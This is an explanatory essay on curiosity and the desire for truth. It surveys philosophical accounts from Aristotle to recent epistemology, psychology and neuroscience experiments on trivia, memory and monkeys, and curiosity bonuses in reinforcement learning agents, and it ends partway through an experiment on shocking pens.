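# Curiosity as a motive for truth in people and in reinforcement learning agents

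## What does it mean to want truth for its own sake?

Curiosity is a state that moves an agent to answer a question or learn about something. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what it aims at and whether it is admirable. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires and trivia quizzes, and in recent decades engineers have built stand-ins for it into machines that learn by trial and error. Much of this work relies on the same few distinctions, and one ordinary example illustrates most of them.

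Wanting truth for its own sake is an intrinsic motive, while wanting it as a means to something else is an instrumental one. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2008) quotes examples of both from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman. A patient who asks a physician for a diagnosis in order to get well has an instrumental motive, as does a buyer comparing prices at car dealerships. Someone who reads that the dinosaurs died out rather suddenly and wants to know why has an intrinsic motive, since nothing practical depends on the answer. Grimm also discusses the philosopher Michael Lynch, who points to very abstract mathematical conjectures, where knowing the truth would bring people no closer to anything else they want. Many real cases are mixed. For example, a palaeontologist may want both the answer and a professorship. A rough test is to imagine the payoff gone and see whether the person would still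 want to know.

In *The Virtue of Curiosity*, Ross distinguishes the state of being curious about something now from the trait of curiosity, a lasting disposition to get into that state. Neither is automatically admirable. Ross calls curiosity a virtue only when it is directed at worthwhile questions, arises at suitable times and is not satisfied by the first superficial answer. A student who asks why the Weimar Republic suffered hyperinflation and is content with "imprudent economic policies" has a true answer but very little insight.

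Measurements also suggest that a person's general curiosity (the trait) is a poor guide to how curious they are about a particular question (the state). In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025) asked 1,218 American adults to rate, from 1 to 10, how curious they were to learn the answer to each of 63 trivia questions. They measured the trait with a ten-item questionnaire, which included statements such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas". The two scores correlated at only 0.23, which means that they share about five per cent of their variance. Older people scored slightly lower on the trait (a correlation of −0.18 with age) and slightly higher on the state (0.16). These are small effects from a single survey, and trivia is only one trigger for curiosity, so the age pattern deserves some caution.

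Curiosity about one question differs from a standing desire for truth, which is a lasting, general desire to believe what is true and not what is false, whatever the question. Someone who wonders what killed the dinosaurs stops wondering once they have a good answer. (It is disputed whether such curiosity aims at knowledge, as Haziza argues in *Curious to Know* (2022), or simply at an answer.) A standing desire for truth would outlast every answer and extend to questions that hardly anyone asks, such as Grimm's example of how many motes of dust are on his desk.

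Wanting a particular answer for its own sake is different from wanting truth in general, though the two are easy to confuse because both desires can be intrinsic. A person could want a thousand particular answers for their own sake and have no general desire for truth, much as someone can love many people without loving humanity. Conversely, a cautious investor might want true beliefs on every subject purely because errors cost money. The dinosaur case supports only the claim about wanting an answer for its own sake.

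### Rules about belief

An epistemic norm is a rule about what to believe. In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard give examples from everyday talk ("You shouldn't jump to conclusions") and from philosophy ("Only believe what you know"). People treat these rules as authoritative. For example, a shipowner who believes that his ship is seaworthy because repairs would be expensive has made some kind of mistake, even if the ship comes home safely. Where does that authority come from?

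One possible view is that people ought to believe what their evidence supports, and that nothing more basic explains why. A desire for truth could explain it. Rules of the form "if you want this, do that", which philosophers call hypothetical imperatives, are familiar and not very mysterious. Anyone who wants to catch the early train has a reason to get up. Similarly, if people want the truth, and following the evidence is the best way to get it, they have a reason to believe what their evidence supports. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, quotes W. V. Quine's description of the theory of how to believe as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking".

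If the norms of belief rest on desire, that could be a specific desire for truth or any desire at all. Hilary Kornblith's *Epistemic normativity* (1993) takes the broader option, grounding the norms in desire while holding that they apply to everyone. As McGrath reconstructs the argument, anyone who wants anything, and who uses beliefs to weigh costs and benefits, has reason to favour ways of thinking that deliver truths. The specific option has an obvious problem with people who lack the desire for truth. Hannon and Woodard describe Max, who has missed the last episode of his favourite series and badly wants not to know how it ends. When a colleague walks in shouting that Lucia dies, Max would still be at fault, as a believer, if he refused to accept it. Whether people have a standing desire for truth therefore matters beyond psychology, because one account of why anyone ought to be reasonable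 depends on it.

### Aristotle, Augustine and Hume

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with the claim that "all men by nature desire to know", and offers as a sign of it the delight people take in their senses, above all sight, even when they are not about to do anything. (The phrase can also mean a desire for understanding, as Cherubin points out in *Notes on Aristotle's Metaphysics A1-2*.) Aristotle also argues that people began to philosophise out of wonder at things such as the moon and the stars, and only after they had secured nearly all the necessities of life, so they must have wanted knowledge for itself and not for some further use. This supports a weaker claim than his opening one, since leisured priests doing mathematics in Egypt are evidence only that some people want some knowledge for itself. Augustine, writing around the year 400, agreed that people have this desire but condemned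 it. *The Confessions of St. Augustin* classes curiosity as a temptation, "the lust of the eyes", and distinguishes it from ordinary pleasure on the grounds that pleasure seeks beautiful and fragrant things, while curiosity will draw a crowd to a mangled corpse that makes everyone turn pale. Augustine counts the study of nature's secrets as a symptom of the same disease, because there too people want nothing except to know, and he admits that he is still prone to curiosity himself, as when a lizard catching flies distracts him.

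In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume doubted that truth itself is what attracts people. He notes that a pair of compasses can establish that two bodies are equal as soundly as a geometrical proof can, yet only the proof gives much pleasure. Long sums are likewise boring, though their results are as true as those of the deepest algebra. Hume concludes that the pleasure comes chiefly from exercising the mind. The truth must also seem important enough to hold the inquirer's attention, even if the inquirer doesn't care about what makes it important. This complicates the test of taking the payoff away. Hume describes scholars who ruined their health pursuing truths they thought useful to the world, though they had no concern for the world's interests, and who would have stopped at once on learning that the results were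 useless. He compares them to a rich man who hunts partridges for hours but gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because crows are not good to eat. The man hardly cares about the dinner, but during the hunt he comes to care a lot about hitting the bird. Hume explains nosiness differently, because people who are desperate to know their neighbours' business rely on what others report and so don't exercise their minds. He attributes their curiosity to the liveliness of a settled belief and the discomfort of doubt, which wavers between one idea and another. A stranger may be indifferent to a town's gossip but become as curious as the natives after living there for a while.

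### Learning in a maze

Hume describes a hunter who enjoys the chase and so comes home with birds. Engineers have used a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that bring more reward.

An agent must find its way through a maze of chambers, each with four doors. One door leads onward, and the other three end the attempt and send the agent back to the entrance. To reach the exit, the agent must choose the right door ten times in a row. The state is the chamber the agent is in, and the action is its choice of door. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) defines as a mapping from states to the probabilities of the possible actions. An untrained agent might give each door a probability of one in four. Some agents also have a world model, which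 predicts what will happen next given what the agent does, for example that the north door of chamber three opens into chamber four. The extrinsic reward is the reward for the task itself, here one point at the exit and nothing anywhere else.

Training aims at the largest total reward over time, and usually gives later rewards less weight. In Yuan's notation the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

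where R₁ is the reward after the first move, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that goes straight to the exit collects its point on the tenth move, which makes the whole trip worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the entrance.

The trouble is getting there the first time. An agent that picks doors at random finds ten right ones in a row with a probability of one in 4¹⁰, which is one in 1,048,576. Every other attempt earns zero, and zero teaches it nothing. The arithmetic of Q-learning, a standard method that Yuan describes, makes this plain. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q of how good each action is in each state, and after every move it changes that estimate by

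α × [R + γ × (best estimate in the next state) − (old estimate)]

where α is a step size. Suppose that all the estimates start at zero. As long as R is zero too, the bracket contains 0 + 0 − 0, and no estimate ever changes. After a hundred thousand attempts the odds are still about ten to one that the agent is exactly where it began.

A small reward in the wrong place can be just as bad. If one of the wrong doors in the first chamber hides a coin worth a tenth of a point, the agent will soon find it, learn to prefer that door and have little reason to try the others. Yuan compares this to a gambler at a row of slot machines who, after a few pulls, settles on whichever has paid best so far and may never discover the machine that pays better. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation dilemma. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action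 in every state forever, which no agent comes close to doing in a large environment.

Researchers therefore add a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward that the learning system computes for itself when the agent meets something new, surprising or instructive. There are many formulas for the bonus, and the simplest rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. The agent now gets some reward for choosing the first right door. Its estimate of that door's value rises, so it chooses the door more and reaches the second chamber often enough to try the doors there. If it never forgot a discovery, it would need about four tries per chamber on average and about forty for the whole maze, compared with about a million without the bonus. Real agents do worse than this. The bonus also fades as chambers become familiar, which Yuan considers a serious weakness because an agent can lose its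 incentive to explore before it finds the exit.

Engineers also call the bonus "intrinsic reward", which is easy to confuse with an intrinsic motive. "Intrinsic" here means that the learning system computes the reward instead of receiving it from the task. Designers usually add the bonus as a means of getting the agent to the exit. But the bonus depends only on what the agent has encountered so far, so an agent trained on it alone would keep exploring even if there were no exit.

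### The envelope and the die

The effect of a surprise bonus on an agent depends on the kind of uncertainty the agent faces. Suppose a sealed envelope holds a card with a number from one to six on it, and a fair die lies next to the envelope. Before anyone opens the envelope or rolls the die, a sensible guesser gives each number a probability of one in six in both cases. The uncertainty is therefore the same, log₂ 6 or about 2.6 bits.

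Opening the envelope permanently removes uncertainty about the number on the card, because the number doesn't change and anyone who has read it can predict it perfectly. Uncertainty that more evidence would remove is called reducible, or "epistemic". Rolling a die settles only that roll and leaves the next one as uncertain as before. Uncertainty due to chance, which no evidence removes, is called irreducible, or "aleatoric".

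A die can present both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Someone who does not know whether it is fair can find out by rolling it a few thousand times, so that uncertainty is reducible, like the uncertainty about the envelope. So is uncertainty about a roll that has already landed under a cup. Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the predictor can observe, since a machine that filmed the throw in enough detail might predict the result correctly more than one time in six. But an agent that sees only the upturned face cannot improve its predictions once it has learned that the die is fair. Every further roll still surprises it by 2.6 bits, so an agent rewarded for surprise could keep earning reward from the die indefinitely, but only once from the envelope.

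## What does curiosity aim at: truth, knowledge or an answer?

A convincing answer usually ends curiosity, even if it is wrong. Whether the curious person got what they wanted depends on what curiosity is a desire for, and philosophers disagree about that. Some now doubt that it is a desire at all.

Four cases distinguish the rival accounts fairly well. A toddler turns a new toy over and over. An octopus in a tank handles a plastic snowflake as often after a meal as when hungry, which Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, takes as a sign that it isn't mistaking the toy for food. A football fan asks a friend who won last night, and the friend misremembers and names the wrong team, but the fan thinks no more about it. Another fan says, "I know who won, but I'm curious who won."

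### True belief, knowledge and finding out

Most philosophers who have said what curiosity is have done so in passing. Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, collects their remarks. Richard Foley and Alvin Goldman describe curiosity as wanting true beliefs, while Timothy Williamson describes it as wanting to know. The difference matters because a person can believe something true by luck. Someone who guesses the winner and comes to believe the guess has a true belief but doesn't know who won. (Foley also moves quickly from saying that people are curious about the world to saying that they want true beliefs, which may amount to a standing desire for truth.)

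Jonathan Kvanvig is the only author in Whitcomb's survey who argues for an account of what curiosity aims at. He holds that, from the curious person's own point of view, the aim is to ascertain whether something is so. He thinks a mature science, describing curiosity from the outside, would call it a desire for "perceived truth" that ends when the person becomes convinced of an answer.

### The argument from missing concepts

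Kvanvig avoids the words "true" and "know" in his inside description because of toddlers and animals. His argument, applied to knowledge, runs as follows.

1. If curiosity is a desire for knowledge, a curious creature must want something like "that I know what this is".
2. Only a creature that has the concept of knowledge can want that.
3. Toddlers and many animals are curious but lack the concept of knowledge.
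4. So curiosity is not a desire for knowledge.

The same argument counts against Foley and Goldman if "true belief" replaces "knowledge". But Whitcomb points out that it counts equally against Kvanvig, because toddlers lack the concept of ascertaining something as well as the concept of knowing it.

Whitcomb accepts that toddlers lack the concepts and thinks the mistake is in the first premise. When Aristotle was thirsty he wanted H₂O, though he had no concept of H₂O, because he wanted it under another description, as water. Whitcomb rejects the idea that toddlers likewise want knowledge under another description, because a toddler seems able to be curious without any idea of the state that would satisfy the curiosity. He concludes that a desire need not have its own satisfaction as part of its content. He argues that the content of curiosity is a question, whereas the content of a belief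 is a proposition, something true or false. To have a question in mind, a child needs only ideas of the things it is about, such as the box and what might be in it. Whitcomb adds that people express beliefs by asserting and curiosity by asking questions. His full view is that curiosity is a desire whose content is a question and which only knowledge satisfies.

Friedman (2014), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, argues that questions are the contents of curiosity and related states, including wondering, investigating and suspending judgment. A question has possible answers but is itself neither true nor false. Whether Tenzing Norgay reached the top of Everest, for example, is a question with exactly two possible answers. English grammar fits her view, since Alice can be curious about why dogs wag their tails but not curious that they do, whereas she can know both. Friedman puts only limited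 weight on this, because people also have beliefs about who robbed the bank, and nobody infers that those beliefs have questions as their contents. Stronger evidence is that curiosities stand in logical relations. If one person is curious about who ate the last slice of pizza and another about whether Alice did, learning that John ate it settles both, while learning that Alice didn't eat it settles only the second. Friedman argues that the other candidates for the content of curiosity all fail. She is less definite than Whitcomb about what satisfies curiosity, and writes that coming to know "(or something similar)" relieves it.

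Haziza defends the older view that curiosity is a desire to know. One of Haziza's replies to the argument about animals is that the evidence that toddlers and cats are curious is equally good evidence that they want to know things. People call cats curious, but they also say that a cat wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about the cat's own perception. Animals approach, sniff and circle strange objects, but a human who did that would count as wanting to know what the object was.

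The other reply concerns the second premise. Both sides agree that curious animals can detect their own ignorance and respond to it. Haziza argues that if an agent can tell whether a condition holds, and reliably brings it about when it doesn't, the agent can have mental states about that condition, whatever concepts it lacks. This principle is broad, since a thermostat detects that a room is cold and reliably warms it. Whether the principle applies to thermostats depends on what counts as an agent. The two sides still disagree about how much detecting one's own ignorance amounts to, and studying cats won't settle that.

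Haziza ends up defending a narrower view of curiosity than "wanting to know". The desire must be intrinsic, which rules out a patient who only needs to know whether the pharmacy is open. It must be a desire to come to know, because people can also want to keep the knowledge they have. Stronger desires can override it, since someone might be curious about the contents of a box but refuse to look because the knowledge would kill them.

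Haziza's new evidence for this view is how people use the phrase "curious to". If Ann is curious to see Bob's painting, then once she has seen it she may want to see it again for pleasure, but she is no longer curious to. "I'm curious to go to sleep" sounds odd unless the speaker expects to find something out by sleeping, and "I'm curious to guess who won" sounds wrong even though people often want to guess. This pattern makes sense if being curious to do something means wanting to do it in order to know something. It is good evidence about what people mean by "curious", but weaker evidence about curiosity in an octopus, and a theory of the underlying state could be right even if it conflicted with how some English sentences sound.

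### An urge to investigate

Carruthers (2024), in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity*, sets out a dilemma for anyone who defines curiosity as a desire for knowledge. Either it is hard to see how cats and rats, let alone birds and bees, could be curious, or these animals have a kind of self-awareness for which there is no evidence. He had earlier responded by taking the content of curiosity to be a question, as Whitcomb and Friedman do. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, an undated manuscript on his university web page, drops question contents as well.

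On this theory, when a rat meets an object it doesn't recognise, groups of neurons that stand for the familiar possibilities compete with each other and with a separate group that signals ignorance. If the ignorance signal wins, it directly triggers urges to look, approach and sniff. The rat's brain also predicts what these movements will lead to and marks the prediction as attractive, which lets the rat weigh exploring against hunger or fear. Learning is then rewarding, the ignorance signal weakens, and the urge to explore fades, all without the rat thinking about knowledge or asking itself a question.

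*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* raises two main objections to the view that the content of curiosity is a question. The first is that curiosity fades gradually, while a simple question is either answered or not. If a rat pup wondered "what is near here?", finding one corner of the maze should satisfy it, yet it keeps exploring. Defenders of the view can make the question more specific (something like "what are the main landmarks here, in enough detail to get around?"), but it is then hard to believe that a rat pup, let alone a bee, has it in mind. The second objection concerns competing motives. Someone watching a grizzly bear approach may be both curious about what it will do and afraid of it, and has to weigh one against the other. Fear makes the bear's approach seem bad, but it is much less clear how a question could seem good or bad in the same sense.

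The theory suits the toddler and the octopus well. On this theory, people also look at things they know will upset them, such as the corpse that Augustine said draws a crowd, because resisting a strong urge to look is itself unpleasant. The theory has more trouble with adults. A person who wonders what killed the dinosaurs and learns that some had feathers is probably pleased to know it, but is still wondering. The ignorance signal must therefore be specific enough that learning about feathers doesn't turn it off, and it must also reproduce the logic in Friedman's pizza case. In the manuscript, Carruthers allows that a question may be implicit in such signals but calls this a "mere gloss" on the real explanation. That is plausible for a rat in a maze, but for someone reading about dinosaurs, the question seems to determine which facts would count. Direct evidence is also thin. Carruthers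 assembles the theory from established findings about movement and emotion, and argues for it largely because it is simpler and covers more animals. He notes that he knows of no data showing that the mechanism in insects resembles the one in mammals.

### Feeling fed and being nourished

The case of the misinformed fan seems to support Kvanvig, because she became convinced and stopped asking. Whitcomb replies by comparing curiosity to hunger, using an imaginary pill that acts on the nervous system to make a hungry person feel nourished without eating. He says the pill only seems to satisfy their hunger, because satisfying a desire means getting what it is a desire for. One of his referees thought the pill might really satisfy hunger. Whitcomb answers that it does nothing for hunger's wider role in keeping the body alive, and that hunger is more plausibly a desire for nourishment than for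 the feeling of it. In the same way, a false answer can end the fan's search and leave her curiosity unsatisfied without her noticing.

The accounts disagree about this case. Foley, Goldman, Williamson, Haziza and Whitcomb must all say that the fan did not get what she wanted, because they take curiosity to be a desire for true belief or for knowledge. Kvanvig, viewing her from outside, would say that she did. Friedman's "something similar" is compatible with either answer. On Carruthers's account, the ignorance signal has stopped and the urge is over, though he grants that the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge, as the function of hunger is to take in nutrients.

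Part of this dispute is about the word "satisfied", which can mean that a desire has ended or that the person has got what she wanted. The way people react to correction favours Whitcomb. When the fan hears that her friend was mistaken, she wants the real result and regards the earlier answer as useless, however convincing her friend was. Kvanvig could say that the correction destroyed her conviction and so made her curious again. That correctly predicts her behaviour, but it doesn't explain why she thinks she was given the wrong thing the first time.

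The hunger comparison also suggests how an octopus could want knowledge without having any idea of it, since a hungry animal needs no concept of a nutrient. Nagel uses this to defend the view that curiosity is an intrinsic desire for knowledge. She proposes that surprise steers curious animals towards knowledge as inner signals steer hungry animals towards food. Creatures that learn by correcting their predictions gain knowledge when events violate their expectations, so an appetite for surprise leads them to it. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* uses the same comparison to argue against a desire for knowledge, because a hungry animal may simply aim to eat the thing in front of it without representing nutrients as its goal. The two accounts describe the animal's behaviour similarly but disagree about whether a state can be a desire for something that is not part of its content.

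None of this shows whether curiosity aims at knowledge or only at true belief, since the fan had neither. Whitcomb uses a lottery to distinguish them. Someone holds one of an enormous number of tickets and is curious whether it will lose, which it will. The odds justify the belief that it will lose, and the belief is true, but it would be a mistake to let that belief replace curiosity before the draw. Only knowing the result settles the question. A defender of the true-belief view could reply that the ticket-holder merely thinks losing very likely, and would stop being curious if they fully believed the ticket would lose.

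Whitcomb's view is harder to accept in Gettier cases, where someone has good reasons for a true belief that is right by luck. Suppose a tourist driving through a district full of barn façades happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. Most philosophers would deny that the tourist knows this. Whitcomb must say that the tourist's curiosity remains unsatisfied and that settling the matter there is a mistake, though an excusable one, like that of a driver misled about the speed limit by an optical illusion. This depends on linking the claim that inquiry properly ends in knowledge with the claim that it properly ends where curiosity is satisfied. Someone who accepts the first claim could still think that the tourist has found out everything they were curious about.

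### Knowing and still wondering

A fan who says "I know who won, but I'm curious who won" sounds confused, and Whitcomb explains this the same way he explains continuing to eat after a full meal. He says he checks his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, and thinks this is a mistake because he stays curious after getting the knowledge that should have ended his curiosity. The fan's sentence is weaker evidence that curiosity aims at knowledge than it seems, because anyone who knows who won also has a true belief about it and is normally convinced of it. Foley, Goldman and Kvanvig can therefore all explain why the sentence sounds wrong.

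Some philosophers have turned the point into an epistemic norm, the Ignorance Norm, according to which nobody ought to be curious about a question whose answer they know. Smith (2025), in *Curiosity and Mental Search*, argues that it is false. Claire's colleague Damian told her last month that he would be spending the term in Paris. Yesterday she could not remember this and was curious about why he had missed a talk, and today it came back to her. Nobody told her anything new in between, so she knew the answer all along. Defenders of the norm can say that Claire broke it blamelessly because she thought she didn't know. But people searching their memory often know perfectly well that the answer is in there somewhere. Smith cites experiments from the 1960s in which people who strongly felt that they knew an answer they couldn't produce were three times more likely to pick it out of a list.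 Curiosity rises with that feeling, and she argues that it helps people by keeping them searching. If so, there is nothing to excuse. (She allows that causation is hard to establish here, and treats it as a reasonable hypothesis that the feeling of knowing triggers curiosity, which then drives the search.)

Smith suggests a weaker norm, that people ought not to be curious about an answer they know and have in mind. This explains why the fan sounds confused, since listeners assume he has the answer in mind as he speaks. It also creates a problem for the knowledge view, because Claire cannot come to know what she already knows. Haziza's desire "to come to know" therefore does not fit her, and neither does Whitcomb's claim that curiosity is satisfied exactly when a person comes to know the answer. Both could instead say that curiosity aims at having the knowledge available for use, a possibility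 Smith raises. It would be hard to deny that Claire knew the answer, because nearly everything a person knows is out of mind at any given moment. Carruthers's theory may need no change, since a failure of recall could set off an ignorance signal whether or not the answer is stored.

### What a machine would need

To meet the strictest versions of the true-belief and knowledge views, a machine would have to represent its own beliefs as true, or as knowledge, and act to get more such beliefs. On Haziza's looser standard, it would be enough for the machine to count as an agent, reliably detect what it doesn't know, set out to learn it for its own sake and stop once it had. Kvanvig's outside description is the easiest to satisfy by accident, because it would fit a machine that searched until its confidence passed some threshold, even if its answer was wrong. Whitcomb and Friedman would require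 the machine to represent a question, perhaps as a set of possible answers. Whitcomb would add that its curiosity is satisfied only when it knows which answer is correct, and its own confidence can't guarantee that. Carruthers requires a signal of ignorance that sets off investigation and a reward for learning that weakens the signal. The maze agent with a curiosity bonus comes fairly close to this, although a count of past visits is only a rough measure of ignorance. Nagel's account requires a reward for surprise, in an agent and a world where surprise leads to knowledge. The fair die doesn't meet this condition, because it would surprise an agent without adding to its knowledge.

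## Do people want truth in general, or only some answers?

Most experiments on curiosity offer people one answer at a time, so they cannot by themselves show that anyone has a general desire for truth. At least three hypotheses could explain why people seek answers they cannot use.

People might have a standing desire for truth in general, and each curiosity might be that desire applied to a particular question. They should then want to know the answer to any question at least slightly, even a dull one, and should want bad news as well as good. Alternatively, they might have many separate curiosities, about dinosaurs or neighbours or football, and no general desire for truth. Their interest should then vary a lot from one question to the next, and most questions should not interest them. Or they might find open questions uncomfortable and simply want them settled. Any convincing answer would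 then do, true or not, and they should be keenest to settle the questions they are most uncertain about.

### Half-knowing the answer

George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, from his 1994 review *The Psychology of Curiosity*, holds that curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), by Kang, Hsu and colleagues including Loewenstein, summarises the theory. People who know nothing about a subject don't aspire to know much about it. Learning a little raises that aspiration faster than it adds to their knowledge, so their curiosity grows. It fades once they have learned enough to close the gap.

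The theory predicts that people are most curious when they half-know an answer. Kang and colleagues tested this on 19 students at the California Institute of Technology, who read 40 trivia questions in a brain scanner. For each question the students silently guessed the answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and reported how confident they were in the guess. With that confidence written as P, from 0 to 1, the researchers measured uncertainty as P(1 − P), which is zero when a student is sure of being right or sure of being wrong and largest when P is one half. The curve that fitted best was

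curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

where curiosity is in standard deviations above or below each student's own average. It peaks at a confidence of about 46 per cent, where students were half a standard deviation more curious than usual. At full confidence they were nearly 0.9 below their average.

The low-confidence end of the curve is hard to explain by either a general desire for truth or a desire to close questions. P(1 − P) measures uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is different from uncertainty about the answer. Suppose one student is hesitating between two cities as the capital of some country, while another has 32 equally likely candidates. The answer would give the first student one bit of information and the second five. If people simply wanted truth, or wanted to remove uncertainty, the second student should be more curious. Yet her confidence in any guess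 is about 3 per cent, and the curve puts her curiosity about a third of a standard deviation below her average, while the first student's is half a standard deviation above average. A plausible explanation is that a city she has barely heard of would mean little to her, but then her curiosity depends on what she already knows and cares about.

Uncertainty also explains only about a fifth of the variance in curiosity (the correlation was 0.44). Some of the rest is noise, since people are not very consistent when they rate their feelings, but some must come from what the questions were about. The paper's examples of interesting questions averaged 5.72 on the seven-point scale, while its examples of dull ones averaged 2.28.

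### Paying for answers

The left caudate, a part of the brain involved in anticipating rewards, was more active in the scans while students read the questions that made them curious. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect closer attention, so they asked 30 more students to give something up for answers. Ten had 25 tokens to spend on 50 questions, so seeing one answer meant missing another. The other twenty had to wait 5 to 25 seconds to see an answer, and could skip to the next question at any time. Students in both groups were more willing to spend tokens or wait when they were more curious, and the link was statistically significant in 28 of the 30 students individually. A rise in curiosity of one standard deviation went with 3.7 extra seconds of waiting.

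Nothing practical depended on the answers, so the students presumably wanted some of them for their own sake. The waiting experiment is also some evidence against a strong general desire for truth. Students who were short of tokens had to give up some answers however much they loved truth, but skipping a dull question in the waiting experiment saved them 25 seconds at most. Students did skip questions, so any general desire for truth they had was sometimes too weak to make them wait that long.

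People will also risk pain to satisfy curiosity. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 hungry volunteers short films of magic tricks and pictures of food. After each one, the volunteers saw the odds on a wheel of fortune and decided whether to gamble. If they won, they might learn the magician's secret, or get the food, at the end of the session. If they lost, they expected an electric shock of a strength they had already felt. The risk of a shock ranged from about 17 to 83 per cent. At a given level of risk, each one-unit rise in a volunteer's rating of their curiosity about the trick, or their desire for the food, multiplied the odds of gambling by about 2.1.

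Lau and colleagues found no sign that curiosity made people underestimate the danger. They asked another 29 people to estimate their own chances before deciding. The estimates followed the odds on the wheel, and curious people again gambled more. The pattern held for a further 61 people in a scanner, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks, although in that group appetite had a stronger effect than curiosity.

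These experiments are good evidence that people can want an answer for its own sake, and want it quite badly. They are weaker evidence for a general desire for truth, because that desire would apply equally to every secret. It wouldn't explain why the same person gambles to learn the secret of one trick but declines to gamble for another at the same odds, unless some secrets contained more truth than others.

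### Better memory, even for faces

People also remember answers better when the question made them curious. Kang and colleagues had 16 students go through the trivia questions outside the scanner, and 12 returned 11 to 16 days later for a surprise test. Among questions they had first guessed wrongly, they recalled more answers to those that had made them curious.

In *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit* (Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath, 2014), participants waited 14 seconds for the answer to each question, and during the wait they saw a photograph of a stranger's face. In a surprise test about an hour later, they recalled 70.6 per cent of the answers they had been curious about and 54.1 per cent of the others. They also recognised more of the faces that had appeared while they were curious. Their score, correct recognitions minus false alarms,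 was 42.4 per cent for those faces and 38.2 per cent for the rest.

The result for answers is solid. In a second experiment, with a day's delay, Gruber and colleagues found 45.9 per cent against 28.1, and *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* (2022) reports 63 per cent against 40 for questions whose answers participants had said they didn't know. The result for faces is less certain. It came from 19 people and a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. After a day's delay, the advantage appeared only for faces that people recognised confidently.

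Later work has partly confirmed this effect. Murphy, Dehmelt and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*, found it in two experiments, but only for faces that appeared soon after the question. Padulo, Marascia and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat but Not Memory*, found it in both younger and older adults. But a 2024 study, *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts*, used unrelated school facts instead of faces and found that curiosity impaired memory for them. Perhaps a face takes less effort to absorb than a fact, which has to compete with the question on the person's mind.

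The simplest explanation of the memory for the faces is that a question which arouses curiosity briefly puts the brain into a state that favours remembering. The limit that Murphy and colleagues found on the timing fits this quite well. Memory for the faces does not show that a good question arouses a general appetite for knowledge, because nobody in these experiments asked to see the faces or gave anything up for them.

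### Advance news

Animals will choose information that they cannot use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two macaque monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. After a few seconds the monkey received a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it chose. During the wait, one colour brought up a symbol whose shape revealed the size of the drink, while the other brought up a symbol whose shape was unrelated to it. Within days one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other monkey was choosing it almost always.

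The monkeys might have used the news to prepare for the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks. The researchers therefore changed the task so that the news always arrived well before the water, and the monkeys could only choose whether to get the news immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys preferred to get it immediately, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both switched to the other colour. Midbrain cells that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of news, and did so more strongly in the monkey that preferred early news more strongly.

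News was free in this experiment, but *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) found that monkeys also reliably gave up water to see advance information. The University of Rochester, where the work took place, reported that they gave up as much as a quarter of the water.

The monkeys may not have wanted knowledge for its own sake. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that the preference could come from the separate effects of good and bad news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that large and small drinks are equally likely, and that waiting is worth 10 to a monkey that knows the drink is large, 2 if it knows the drink is small, and 5 if it doesn't know. Choosing the news then gives an average of 6, so the monkey will give up some reward for the news even if it doesn't value knowing in itself. *The modulation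 of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) develops a model of this kind, in which animals enjoy looking forward to a reward and surprise changes how much they enjoy the anticipation. The model reproduces the choices of monkeys in a similar task.

Newer work on mice doesn't settle the question either. According to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, Jennifer Bussell and colleagues found that mice were more likely to choose information the longer they had to wait for a drink. Mice could dislike uncertainty, which lasts longer when the wait is longer, or they could enjoy looking forward to the water. If they are savouring the water in advance, they should lose interest in news that is likely to be bad, whereas a dislike of uncertainty, like a desire for truth, predicts that they would still want it.

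### Answers that hurt

Experiments with unpleasant answers can therefore test the savouring account, at least in people. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, argue that curious people will act to resolve uncertainty even when they expect to suffer for it. In one of their experiments, 54 students found pens that an experimenter had supposedly left behind, some of which gave electric shocks. Half the students knew which pens were live, and half knew only that some were. Left alone, the students who didn't know clicked more pens and got more shocks (Scientific American, *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*). They clicked 42 per cent of the pens, while those who knew clicked 14 per cent (Scientific American, *Why People Try Repulsive Things*).

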